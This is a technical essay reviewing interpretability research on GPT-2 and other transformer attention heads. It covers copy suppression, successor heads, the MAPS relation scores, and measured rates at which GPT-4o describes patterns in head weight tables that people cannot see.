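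Yokoi and colleagues illustrated the effect of equal weighting by sampling words in two ways. Drawing each vocabulary word with equal chance gave "scintillation", "rubato" and "skookum", while drawing from running text gave "the" several times, "of" twice and "four". They also found that the choice of weighting can determine whether a statistic is useful. A popular measure of how evenly word embeddings spread out, which weights all words equally, had a correlation of only 0.04 with performance at judging whether sentences have similar meanings, compared with 0.83 for a frequency-weighted measure. These results are for embeddings, not attention heads, so we can't infer from them which way frequency weighting would move the result for L10H7.

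For a head, the best weight for a row is how much attention the head gives that row's token, which we can only measure by running the model. Plain frequency isn't quite right, because if a head never attends to "the", that row doesn't affect the head's output, however common the word is.

### The same test on real text

McDougall and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on a sample of OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and kept every case in which attention head L10H7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention. In 78.24% of these cases, the attended token was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

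This figure weights tokens by use and includes everything the earlier layers wrote into the residual stream, which the table leaves out. Either change could have lowered the share a lot, but it is only about six points below the table's 84.70%. The head probably gives function words little of its strong attention, since a sample full of them would have scored much worse.

The result depends on counting the ten most suppressed tokens. The attended token was the most suppressed of all in about 36% of cases, and was elsewhere in the bottom ten in another 42%. In nine out of ten of the latter cases, the most suppressed token was a close relative, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". McDougall and colleagues suggest that the head suppresses a family of related tokens and not just the one it attends to. If a relative in first place also counts as a success, the success rate rises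 from 36% to about 74%.

They also sampled from the 5% of predictions where removing L10H7 did the most harm. About 80% of the sample met a three-part definition of copy suppression: the model was already predicting a token from the text, the head attended to that token, and the head reduced the model's prediction of it. That 5% supplies half of the total benefit from predictions the head improves. But the sample favours the copy-suppression account, because it excludes the predictions the head makes worse, which are almost as common as those it improves.

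### How much of the head's effect copy suppression explains

To cover all cases, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's predictions moved. They applied two filters:

- On the OV side, they kept only the part of the head's output that lies along the attended token's own unembedding vector, and only where it lowers that token.
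- On the QK side, they kept the output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with an average.

They measured the movement with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. As a yardstick, they replaced the head's whole direct effect on the output with its average. The share explained is then

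1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the whole effect replaced).

If replacing the whole effect moved the predictions by 0.100 and keeping only copy suppression moved them by 0.023, copy suppression's share of the effect would be 77%. The actual share was 76.9%, compared with 81.1% for the OV filter alone and 95.2% for the QK filter alone.

That 76.9% is the paper's main figure, but the appendices make it look less reliable. The first problem is that it depends on the choice of measure. Replacing KL divergence with the model's average loss gives 82%, but harmful and helpful changes can cancel out in an average. Using the absolute change in loss on each prediction gives 45%.

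The second problem is that the baseline is around 50%, not zero. The same kind of filters recovered more than 50% for many other heads in the last three layers, though none scored as high as L10H7.

The QK filter is also a lenient test, because it keeps the head's real attention weights for the tokens that survive. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention to each token using only that token's unembedding direction in the residual stream, and left the OV side unchanged. This recovered only 25%. Allowing related tokens to count, and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, raised the figure to 61% on held-out text. So the QK table was the less faithful guide to what the head does, even though it had the higher count (95.72%).

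Copy suppression still looks like the main thing L10H7 does. It explains most of the head's effect on the predicted probabilities, and no one has found another behavior that explains a comparable share. This conclusion comes from the ablations and could not have been drawn from the vocabulary count.

### Why a high count can't establish a main job

A head can pass the bottom-ten test in every row even if its main effect is not copy suppression. Suppose that, for each attended token, a head lowers that token's logit by 1, raises the logit of one common next word by 5, and leaves all other logits unchanged. The diagonal entry is then the most negative in each of the 50,257 rows, so every row passes. But the head mainly promotes next words, which a count along the diagonal cannot detect.

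Many heads probably also have more than one function. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention layers, then inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of the model's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. They confirmed this without the autoencoders for one head in the eleventh layer, which copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. Removing it hurt performance on each task more than removing any other head in that layer.

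Even the 14 heads are only candidates for having a single role. Kissane and colleagues warn that reading only the ten top-ranked features can make a head look as if it has one role when that role is just more prominent than its others. Ten related features are therefore only weak evidence of a single role, although unrelated features among the ten would be strong evidence against it.

Narrow tests can also lead researchers to choose a label that is too specific. Before 2023, researchers studying the indirect-object task had called L10H7 a negative name mover because it lowered the correct name's logit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reported unexplained heads with negative copying scores, which, on repeated sequences, lowered the logit of the token that would continue the repetition. L10H7 showed both behaviours more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small, and copy suppression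 explains both.

Campregher et al., in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, report a similar correction. Some heads that seemed to favour true facts over false statements in a prompt turned out to suppress copying in general, and strengthening them could also inhibit correct facts.

Newer work on other models has mostly kept to narrow prompts. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used ablation to find the head that did most to favour the correct name over a repeated one in models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each model, this head attended to the repeated name (with average attention of 0.93, 0.34 and 0.53, respectively) and lowered that name's logit. Choosing heads by ablation before checking how they work avoids picking them for a readable table. But the paper did not count over the vocabulary, so its evidence covers only names.

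### Successor heads: a clean table beside a mixed function

The successor heads that Gould and colleagues studied perform a more specific task: they turn a token such as "Monday" into the next one in its natural order. Gould and colleagues reported such heads in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including members of the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families. This range is some evidence against selection bias, because a pattern produced by searching extensively through one model's heads would be unlikely to recur in the others.

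The successor score uses the same kind of OV table, with the first MLP included. It is the share of tokens in an ordered sequence for which the true successor scores highest among the tokens of that sequence. The list of tokens is fixed in advance, so nobody can drop the ones that fail.

The test is easier to pass than the one for L10H7, however, because it compares each token only with others in its own sequence. In the row for "Monday", "Tuesday" has to score higher than the other six days, which would happen one time in seven by chance. The row would still pass if 400 unrelated words scored higher than "Tuesday". Ordered sequences also make up only a small part of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so even a score of 100% leaves nearly all of the table unexamined.

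What lay outside those sequences mattered in practice. Gould and colleagues took the successor head in Pythia-1.4B, L12H0, and looked at ordinary text where removing it made predictions worse. They found four kinds of behaviour:

- succession, where the head promotes the next item after one in the text;
- acronyms, where it helps to form an abbreviation from earlier words;
- copying, where it promotes a token that has already appeared;
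- greater-than, where it promotes a number larger than an earlier one.

The greater-than behaviour is arguably a loose form of succession, but acronyms and copying are not. The successor score can't detect them because it leaves out the rows for ordinary words.

The name "successor head" is still a good guide on numbered lists, where one expects such a head to help. L12H0 helped in all 64 numbered-list examples that Gould and colleagues examined. The claim that it increments ordered tokens when it attends to them is therefore well supported, but the claim that it exists to do so is not. Someone who had seen only the table would have had no reason to doubt the second claim.

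### The attention signature in three other models

A successor head also has to attend to the right token. After "Monday Tuesday Wednesday Thursday Friday", it should attend to "Friday" and promote "Saturday". Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, used this attention pattern to look for successor heads in three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. All three models continued sequences of days, months, ordinals and numbers with 76% to 81% accuracy.

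The top-ranked heads in OLMo and OLMoE put 98% and 95% of their attention on the current item, as expected, but Pythia's put only 7% there and 91% on the previous token. Pythia's head still ranked first because the score compares attention to the current item with attention to other positions, and those positions received almost none because so much went to the previous token.

Xu then replaced the output of the top five heads in each model with its average and measured the drop in accuracy. As a control, he did the same to ten random sets of five heads from the same layers. The changes are in percentage points, with the standard deviation across the ten sets:

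| Model | Accuracy before | Top five heads | Random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.8% | −38.1 | −21.0 ± 29.5 |
| OLMo 1B | 80.5% | −80.5 | −57.5 ± 18.1 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 76.3% | −1.7 | −21.3 ± 31.7 |

In OLMo, removing the five selected heads reduced accuracy to zero, but all five were in the first layer, which is essential for processing the input. Removing five random heads from that layer was nearly as destructive, as the last column shows. In OLMoE, removing the selected heads reduced accuracy less than removing random ones did on average.

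The Pythia results show why one random comparison isn't enough. Xu's first control set caused a drop of only 3.4 points, which made the selected heads look eleven times as important. Across ten random sets, the average drop was 21 points and the largest was 73. At least one random set therefore did more damage than the selected heads, so a p-value from the ranking formula, (b + 1)/(B + 1), can't be below 2/11, or about 0.18.

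Results were clearer for heads that attend to the previous token: removing them lowered performance by 28.0 points in Pythia and 57.6 in OLMoE. Xu regards this as the more reliable causal finding because these heads are not concentrated in the first layer. It suggests that OLMoE relies on moving information between neighbouring positions to continue a sequence, regardless of what the heads that look most like successor heads do.

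These results don't contradict Gould and colleagues, because Xu selected heads by where they attend and never computed the heads' OV tables. A head can attend to the current item and write something unrelated to that item's successor, and Pythia may have a true successor head that the attention test missed. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) avoids this confusion by calling such a pattern "successor-like" attention and stating that the term does not assume the head increments anything.

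The mismatch between pattern and effect also appeared outside sequence tasks. Xu tested the same three models on the indirect-object task, on choosing a year later than a given one, and on recalling which of two people lives in which city. On the indirect-object task, removing a different kind of head did the most harm in each model. For the cities task, he chose the five heads in Pythia that attended most to the right city. They attended nearly as much to the wrong one, and removing them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%.

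## Scoring every head against fixed lists of word pairs

Gould and colleagues had studied successor heads by scoring heads against a list fixed in advance. Elhelo and Geva extended this approach from one function to many. Their method, MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), scores every head in a model against lists of word pairs, such as countries and their capitals. Separately, MAPS uses the language model GPT-4o to describe whatever pattern stands out in a head's table.

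The lists cover 20 relations in four categories: algorithmic (such as a word to its first letter), knowledge (country to capital), linguistic (adjective to comparative) and translation (English to French or Spanish). The six models are GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B.

### How the relation score works

Let D be the list of pairs (s, t) for a relation, and let M be a head's OV table, with attended tokens as rows. The relation score is

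score = (number of pairs in D for which t is in the top-k of row s) / (number of pairs in D).

For the two copying relations, k is 1 in GPT-2 XL, Phi-2 and Pythia, and 3 in Llama-3.1. For all other relations, k is 10 in the first three models and 25 in Llama-3.1. A head counts as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%. A second version of the score is based on whether t is among the k lowest entries, and it identifies heads that suppress the answer.

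The country-capital list for GPT-2 XL has 43 pairs. For the pair France and Paris, the program sorts the 50,257 entries in the "France" row and records a hit if "Paris" is among the ten highest. A head needs hits on at least 15% of the pairs to pass, which means seven hits for this list. If the order of every row were random and independent, each pair would have a 10 in 50,257 chance of a hit, and the expected number of hits for the whole list would be about 0.009. The chance of seven or more would be about 4 in 10¹⁹.

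Of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, 60 passed, and the best had 42 hits out of 43. The method can also give a clear negative result, which someone browsing for themes would rarely get. For homophones, such as "steal" and "steel", only two heads passed in Llama-3.1 70B and none in the other five models.

### Choices that remain after fixing the pairs

Fixing the word pairs in advance prevents anyone from picking out a head's successes, but someone still has to choose the pairs. Elhelo and Geva took pairs from Wikidata, earlier datasets and ChatGPT, and checked many of them by hand or with software. They kept only pairs in which both words were single tokens, then discarded lists with 30 or fewer remaining pairs. This left 19 relations to test on the Llama models, 18 on GPT-2 XL and Phi-2, and 15 on Pythia.

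Words with their own token tend to be common, so these countries aren't a random sample of all countries. To see whether this mattered, Elhelo and Geva repeated one of their behavioural tests, described below, with source words that span several tokens. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the table matched behaviour about as well as it had with single-token words, or better. In the other 11, agreement fell by at most 0.13.

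The larger k for Llama-3.1 barely changes the chance of a hit. Its vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens, so 25 places cover 0.019% of a row, compared with 0.020% for ten places in GPT-2 XL. Elhelo and Geva chose the larger value because Llama has more tokens for the same word, and these variants take up places.

Elhelo and Geva based two other choices on results. The formula for M uses plain embeddings, but in the experiments they passed the embeddings through the first MLP for every model except Llama-3.1 70B, which gave better results without it. They also chose the 15% threshold after trying several and comparing trained heads with random matrices. Because the random matrices helped set the threshold, they are a weaker test of it.

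### What the random matrices rule out

For each layer, Elhelo and Geva drew one random matrix per head, with entries from a normal distribution that had the mean and standard deviation of that layer's real OV matrices. They put each matrix between the model's real embeddings and unembeddings and scored it on the same lists. In five models, no random matrix passed for any relation. In GPT-2 XL, 5 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads.

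This comparison repeats the whole search, so it accounts for the number of heads and relations tried. Taken at face value, it suggests that about 2% of the heads classified in GPT-2 XL passed by luck. But the calculation that treats hits as independent predicts less than one pass in a trillion repetitions, far fewer than even five passes. Hits evidently come in groups, because the embeddings of country names are similar to one another, as are those of capitals.

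The random matrices also have a higher rank than real heads. Matching the standard deviation doesn't correct for this, because multiplying a row by a constant doesn't change the order of its entries. GPT-2 XL represents each position with 1,600 numbers, and a full-size Gaussian matrix uses all 1,600 dimensions, while a trained head passes everything through 64. Two unrelated inputs typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.025 in 1,600 random dimensions but 0.125 in 64. The rows of a random low-rank head are therefore more alike, so its hits would come in larger groups and it would probably pass by luck more often.

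A random baseline with the right rank is easy to build, but it doesn't perfectly match trained heads either. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* compares the overlap between heads in GPT-2 small with the overlap between random 64-dimensional subspaces. On a scale from 0 to 64, random pairs should average 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Even the type of weight pairing closest to this baseline had a noticeably different spread, and the paper advises caution with significance tests that use the baseline.

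Elhelo and Geva ran the random test because they worried that high scores might come from similar embeddings instead of the head's weights. Their random matrices can't rule this out, because they destroy any similarity between "France" and "Paris". Scoring the table for plain copying on the same lists would show which relations a head could pass by loosely copying its input.

### Passing without using the input

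A head could also pass by producing the same output for every input. If every row of a table had the same ten capitals at the top, the head would get 10 hits out of 43, a score of 23%, and would count as mapping countries to capitals even though its output doesn't depend on the country.

This can't explain the best heads, since no fixed set of ten tokens could produce 42 hits, but it could explain some of those scoring between 15% and 23%. The concern is realistic for later layers because Elhelo and Geva found that, in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, the number of different tokens ranked first across a head's rows generally falls with depth.

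A high score is weaker evidence of a mapping when the relation has few possible answers. The pronoun list has about 250 pairs but only a handful of different pronouns, so a head that always raised "he", "she", "it" and "they" could score close to 100%. For first letters, the 25 places in Llama-3.1 could hold nearly the whole alphabet. The best first-letter score in Llama-3.1 70B, 0.95, is therefore weaker evidence than the 0.98 for capitals in GPT-2 XL.

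A related method fits a linear map for each relation, from the model's internal state for a subject, such as a country, to the answer. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that some of these maps did well by choosing among very few answers. For people's universities, the model's next token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by always guessing each relation's most common answer. This was right 30% of the time on average across 79 relations, compared with 42% for a compressed version of the maps on pairs it had not been trained on.

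MAPS has no such baseline, but one would be easy to add. The analyst could shuffle the capitals within the list, pairing France with Tokyo and Japan with Cairo, and score every head again. A head that raises the same capitals whatever the country would score about the same as before, while one that uses the country would lose most of its hits.

### Comparing the table with what heads write

Elhelo and Geva then checked the scores against the running model. They gave it short prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded each head's output at the last word. They multiplied this output by the unembedding matrix and counted a hit if the paired word ("London") was among the top k tokens. The hits gave each head a second score, which they compared with its score from the table.

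They did this twice. In one version each head could attend only to the last word, and in the other it attended normally. These are some of the correlations across heads:

| Relation | Llama-3.1 8B, last word only | Llama-3.1 8B, normal attention | GPT-2 XL, last word only | GPT-2 XL, normal attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
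| Copying | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Product to company | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Workplace of a job | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.20 |

The version with restricted attention is partly a consistency check, because the head applies the same OV matrix as in the table. The two scores can differ only because of a bias term and what earlier layers added to the stream. High correlations still show that a single-token row often remains a good guide deep in the network.

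With normal attention, the correlation also depends on which tokens the head attends to. It drops for most relations in GPT-2 XL but stays high for capitals. The weakest results tend to involve relations that no head represents well. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best head scored only 0.10 for workplaces and 0.18 for products, so there was little variation to correlate.

A high correlation doesn't validate the 15% threshold. In GPT-2 XL, 95% of heads fail the capitals test. If most of them score near zero in both the table and the running model, a few strong heads could produce a correlation of 0.88 even if heads with seven or eight hits behaved unpredictably.

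### Removing the highest-scoring heads

Elhelo and Geva used ablation to test whether the model depends on these heads. For each relation, they wrote a task such as completing "The capital of France is". They set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position and measured accuracy. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads and averaged the results over five draws. They also measured how removing the relation heads affected unrelated control tasks.

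In Pythia 12B, accuracy on capitals fell from 0.97 to 0.00. Removing random heads left it at 0.95, and control accuracy went from 0.89 to 0.90. The results varied across models and relations:

| Model and task | Heads that passed 15% | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, capitals | 31 | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
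| GPT-2 XL, capitals | 60 | 38 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.71, 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, capitals | 26 | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.93, 0.94 |
| Pythia 12B, copying | 9 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |
| Pythia 6.9B, comparatives | 27 | 124 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.68, 0.51 |
| GPT-2 XL, object to category | 17 | 99 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.71, 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, pronouns | 12 | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93, 0.92 |

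At least 44 of the 75 heads removed for capitals in Pythia 12B had scored below 15%, so the test supports the ranking of heads but not the classification of 31 of them as capitals heads. Removing those 31 may have caused most of the damage, but Elhelo and Geva don't report what happens when only they are removed.

The evidence for capitals is strong in all three models in the table. It is weaker for object categories in GPT-2 XL, where the target task lost 0.39 and the control task lost 0.30, so much of the damage may have been general. In Llama-3.1 70B, removing 154 heads had no effect on the pronoun task. The model may have other ways to do the task, or the heads may raise pronouns in general without helping to choose the right one.

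The random heads could come from any layer, while the relation heads were mostly in the middle and upper layers. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) shows why this matters. It studied heads that attend to relevant parts of an image in a vision-language model, and compared each chosen set with random sets from the same layers. When the heads' attention was redirected towards one region of the image, none of the chosen sets steered the answer significantly better than its random counterparts. The effects of individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84. When the heads' attention to the image was blocked, two of the chosen sets did more damage than all 250 of their random counterparts.

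The capitals result for Pythia 12B is much less fragile than the steering results. Five draws can't give a p-value below 1/6 under the ranking formula, but accuracy after removing random heads varied by only about 0.02 between draws. The control tasks also partly make up for the lack of layer matching. They were run with the same 75 heads removed, so damage that came merely from losing heads in important layers should have affected them too.

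However, the way Elhelo and Geva chose control tasks makes the heads look more specialized. They used a relation as a control only if fewer than 15% of the removed heads also counted as implementing it. This excludes the relations most likely to share heads with the target, as capitals and languages might. For four of the ten relations in Pythia 6.9B, no control task qualified. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing a head with several functions shows that the head matters, but not which function it was serving.

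### Heads that pass for several relations

A score of 15% is a low threshold for naming a head after a relation. A head that just passes for capitals in GPT-2 XL misses 36 of the 43 pairs. Elhelo and Geva also found that scores vary widely across heads, with no sharp division between a few specialized heads and the rest, so the number of "capitals heads" depends partly on the threshold they chose.

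Many heads pass for more than one relation. In GPT-2 XL, the counts for the 18 relations add up to 435, even leaving out suppression, but only 250 heads passed for anything, so classified heads average at least 1.7 relations each. Of these heads, 38% passed in more than one of the four categories, compared with 29% in Phi-2, 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in both Llama models. The lists differ between models, so these percentages aren't strictly comparable.

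Well-known heads can pass for relations that their labels don't cover. Wang and colleagues had identified three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small, which copy the correct name in the indirect-object task, and two negative name movers, which suppress it. MAPS classified all five as expected, but each also passed for many other relations. In GPT-2 medium, many of the heads already known for moving names or colours also passed for general copying, capitals, languages or the next year.

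MAPS found 21 more name-copying heads in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had already identified six of these as backups, which take over when the main heads are removed. Their original list was accurate for their task but couldn't show how many heads in the model can copy names.

A head can pass for several relations without having several functions. Christ and colleagues applied each of their linear maps to the subjects of every other relation. The maps for the typical gender of an occupation, of a university degree and of a personal characteristic worked about equally well on one another's subjects, with accuracy around 0.65. The researchers conclude that the maps mostly extract broad properties, such as gender or country, and don't represent separate relations. Another group of maps worked on one another's relations mainly because the answer resembled the subject, as with theorems named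 after mathematicians.

Something similar could happen in MAPS. A head that raises any word associated with a country could match both the capitals list and the languages list. A head that loosely copies its input could match lists from different categories, since "France" and "Paris" may have similar embeddings, as may "big" and "bigger" or 1728 and 1729. The 38% figure therefore counts heads that match several lists, and fewer heads may have several distinct functions.

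Measurements on running text also suggest that most heads don't specialize cleanly. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) classifies where the 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend, excluding "sinks", the positions that absorb surplus attention. In the median head, the most common operation accounted for less than a quarter of the remaining attention.

A high score for a relation doesn't predict when a head will apply it. Head 8.11 in GPT-2 small scores 0.88 for name copying. When the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, the head copied 23% of names. When the prompt instead gave two examples of a name mapped to itself and then a new name, it copied 92%, although the OV table was the same. Elhelo and Geva attribute such changes to how much attention the head gives the name. That attention depends on the context and on the QK matrix, which MAPS doesn't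 examine.

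## Automated descriptions of heads and how often they see patterns that are not there

With a fixed list of word pairs, researchers can only find functions they have already thought of. None of the 20 relations in MAPS, for example, describes a head that turns "week" into "month". Elhelo and Geva therefore also start from the head itself. A program selects the rows of the OV table where the head acts most strongly, and GPT-4o describes any pattern it finds in them. Millidge and Black had already noticed that GPT-3, when labelling singular vectors, tended to name themes in lists that had none. Elhelo and Geva asked people to check a sample of GPT-4o's answers, so we can estimate how often it described patterns that were not there.

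### How the program chooses 30 tokens

Dar and colleagues had read the largest entries of the whole table. Elhelo and Geva see two problems with this: tokens with long vectors get large entries whatever the head does, and one row can supply most of the list. They rank tokens instead by how much the head stretches them:

saliency(t) = ‖e_t W_OV‖ / ‖e_t‖.

Here e_t is the embedding of token t, and the bars stand for the length of a vector. If a token's embedding has length 3 and the head's output for it has length 6, the token's saliency is 2. A token with an embedding of length 1 and an output of length 3 has a saliency of 3 and ranks higher, even though its entries in the table are probably smaller. The program takes the 30 tokens with the highest saliency and lists the five highest-scoring outputs for each, for a total of 150 pairs.

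These pairs are almost entirely different from the largest entries. Elhelo and Geva compared the two selections for the heads of GPT-2 XL using Jaccard similarity, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both sets. The average was 0.01, which for two lists of 150 pairs means about three pairs in common. The evidence the labeller gets therefore depends largely on the selection rule, and two careful analysts could label the same head from lists that barely overlap. They might still choose the same label, since different pairs can show the same theme, but the comparison covers only the pairs, not the resulting descriptions.

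The singular value decomposition shows what the saliency rule favours. If the head's singular values are σ_i and its input directions are u_i, then

saliency(t)² = Σ σ_i² cos²(e_t, u_i).

A token scores highly when its embedding points along the head's strongest input directions. If one direction dominates, the top 30 tokens will all align with it and tend to resemble one another. Their outputs will also be similar, because the head maps that input direction to one output direction. The list's coherence is then partly a result of how the tokens were selected. The list does show the head's strongest function, but it may miss a second function that uses weaker directions.

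*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* lists a head's typical tokens by another rule. It subtracts the average unembedding vector from each token's vector, rescales the result to length 1, and measures how much of it lies in the head's subspace. This rule ignores the singular values, so a direction the head hardly uses counts as much as its strongest one.

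Saliency also corrects only the input side of the table. It removes the effect of the input embedding's length, but the five outputs still come from the ordinary scores, where a token with a long unembedding vector can appear under many inputs. Elhelo and Geva found that the skew of saliency scores across the vocabulary rises and then falls sharply in the early layers, then stays fairly steady. In later layers, heads act more evenly on the whole vocabulary, so the top 30 tokens are less representative of what a head does.

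### What GPT-4o described

The prompt gives GPT-4o the goal of describing the inputs and "the function that produces these mappings", which assumes that such a function exists. GPT-4o may answer "Unclear" if no clear pattern is visible. It described a pattern for 62% of the heads. The rate was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers and 20–60% in the early and last layers.

The count is slightly conservative. GPT-4o sometimes explained in a sentence that it saw no pattern, so the program treated any reply containing the string "clear" as finding none. This rule would also discard a reply that began "There is a clear pattern".

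In one striking published example, a head in GPT-2 XL maps "Jedi" to "lightsaber" and "Klingon" to "starship". Another head, in Pythia 6.9B, gives years for historical names, such as 1943 for "Roosevelt" and 1800 for "Napoleon", but it also gives 1870 and "railroad" for "lantern". GPT-4o's description of this head mentions years and terms of historical significance, which is loose enough to cover the outputs for "lantern" too.

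The head that extends time periods, also in Pythia 6.9B, maps weeks to months, months to years and years to decades. However, nine of the eleven rows that Elhelo and Geva print for it are for forms of two words, "week" and "month". These forms have similar embeddings, so they also have similar saliency. The pattern looks real, but the printed rows support it with only about four independent words.

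### How often people saw no pattern

Five graduate students checked a random sample of 272 heads, 138 from Pythia 6.9B and 134 from GPT-2 XL. For each head, an annotator read the 30 rows and GPT-4o's description, then judged whether there was a pattern and whether GPT-4o was right about that. Under the fairly strict instructions, a pattern had to hold in at least 20 of the 30 rows, and a theme that linked only the inputs did not count.

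In 80% of cases, GPT-4o was right about whether a head had a pattern. In 87% of its errors, it described a pattern that the annotator couldn't see. These errors account for about 17% of all heads (20% × 87%). If GPT-4o described patterns in 62% of heads, then the annotator couldn't see the pattern in about 28% of those heads.

Another published figure provides a check. Where annotators did see a pattern, GPT-4o described one 95% of the time. The remaining 13% of its errors, about 7 heads, must be the 5% it missed, so annotators saw a pattern in roughly 141 heads. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

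| | GPT-4o described a pattern | GPT-4o said it was unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator saw a pattern | 134 | 7 | 141 |
| Annotator saw none | 47 | 84 | 131 |
| Total | 181 | 91 | 272 |

In this reconstruction, GPT-4o described 67% of the sampled heads, and 26% of those descriptions had no visible pattern behind them. The published percentages are rounded, so the true share in the sample could be from 24% to 28%, which is consistent with the simpler estimate.

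In the reconstruction, GPT-4o described a pattern in 47 of the 131 heads where people saw none. This 36% rate is more useful for judging a labeller, but its effect depends on how many heads have a pattern to begin with. Suppose GPT-4o always finds 95% of real patterns and invents one for 36% of the other heads. In a layer where 90% of heads have a pattern, only 4% of its descriptions would be invented. In a layer where 20% do, it would describe 48% of heads, and 60% of those descriptions would be invented. The real rate of invention must vary, since GPT-4o described only 20% of heads in some layers. Still, descriptions from early layers deserve much less trust than those from the middle of the network. Elhelo and Geva also found more unnatural patterns and more inaccurate descriptions in the lower layers.

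Some of the 47 descriptions may not be hallucinations. The prompt didn't tell GPT-4o about the 20-row standard, so it may have described a pattern that held in only 12 rows. It may also have recognized links that the annotators missed, such as those between medical terms. However, the annotators could see GPT-4o's description while they judged, so they may have accepted some patterns that they would not have noticed on their own. A better design would have annotators write down their own answer before seeing the description.

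Annotators rated fewer than 2% of descriptions "poor", but they rated a description only when they had seen a pattern and GPT-4o had described one, so the 47 descriptions without a visible pattern were never rated. The paper sorts 107 of the 134 heads with visible patterns into semantic, algorithmic and linguistic categories, with shares that add up to 100%, although annotators could also choose "unnatural". If the other 27 were judged unnatural, only about 59% of GPT-4o's 181 descriptions corresponded to a natural pattern that a person could see.

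### Testing a description on rows it was not written from

Annotators and GPT-4o looked at the same 30 rows, which the program chose for being extreme and which make up 0.06% of the vocabulary. Their agreement therefore shows that a description fits those rows, but not that it would fit the next one. Some descriptions of single weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* did worse on new text, and descriptions of heads may too.

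The improvements Elhelo and Geva propose would not settle this, because they all check the description against the rows it came from. Elhelo and Geva suggest combining several GPT-4o answers, using classifiers that detect hallucinations, or asking a strong model whether the description matches the pairs. These changes could still remove many of the 47 bad descriptions.

A held-out test would use rows that were not used to write the description. For example, the description of the time-period head predicts that "decade" should raise "century". An analyst could give a second language model the description, a new token and five lists of outputs, and ask which list belongs to the token. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. But a capable model could match "decade" with "century" without reading the description, so the analyst would need to repeat the test with a description of an unrelated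 head and count only the improvement over that score as evidence for the original description.

The difficulty of the test also depends on where the four wrong lists come from. If they come from other heads, only one list will be about time, so the model can pick it from the theme alone. Taking them from other rows of the same head makes the test harder, because the model then has to match each input to its output. The head with "Jedi" and "Klingon" might pass the easier version and fail the harder one, in which case "promotes science fiction words" would be a better description than one that claims a mapping.

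How broad a claim the test supports depends on which new rows are used. Testing the description on tokens ranked 31 to 60 by saliency would show whether it covers the head's strongest effects. Testing it on time words from anywhere in the vocabulary would show whether it is right about time words, and testing it on a random sample of rows would show how much of the table it leaves unexplained.

To test the labeller rather than the description, an analyst could replace W_OV with a random matrix of the same rank, run the whole pipeline from saliency to GPT-4o, and count how many random heads GPT-4o describes. Elhelo and Geva used random matrices for the relation scores but not for this pipeline. A control that takes less compute would keep the 30 inputs of a real head and swap the output lists among them. If GPT-4o still gave the same description, the description would be about a theme that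 the whole list shares, not a mapping from inputs to outputs.

Work on attention features comes close to a held-out test. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the output of each head in GPT-2 small and replaced verbal descriptions with explicit rules. A rule such as "If … then" predicts that a feature will be active when the current token is "then" and "If" came earlier. For each feature, they collected the 100 passages that activated it most and 100 random passages that didn't activate it. They chose the rules using half of these passages and tested them on the other half.

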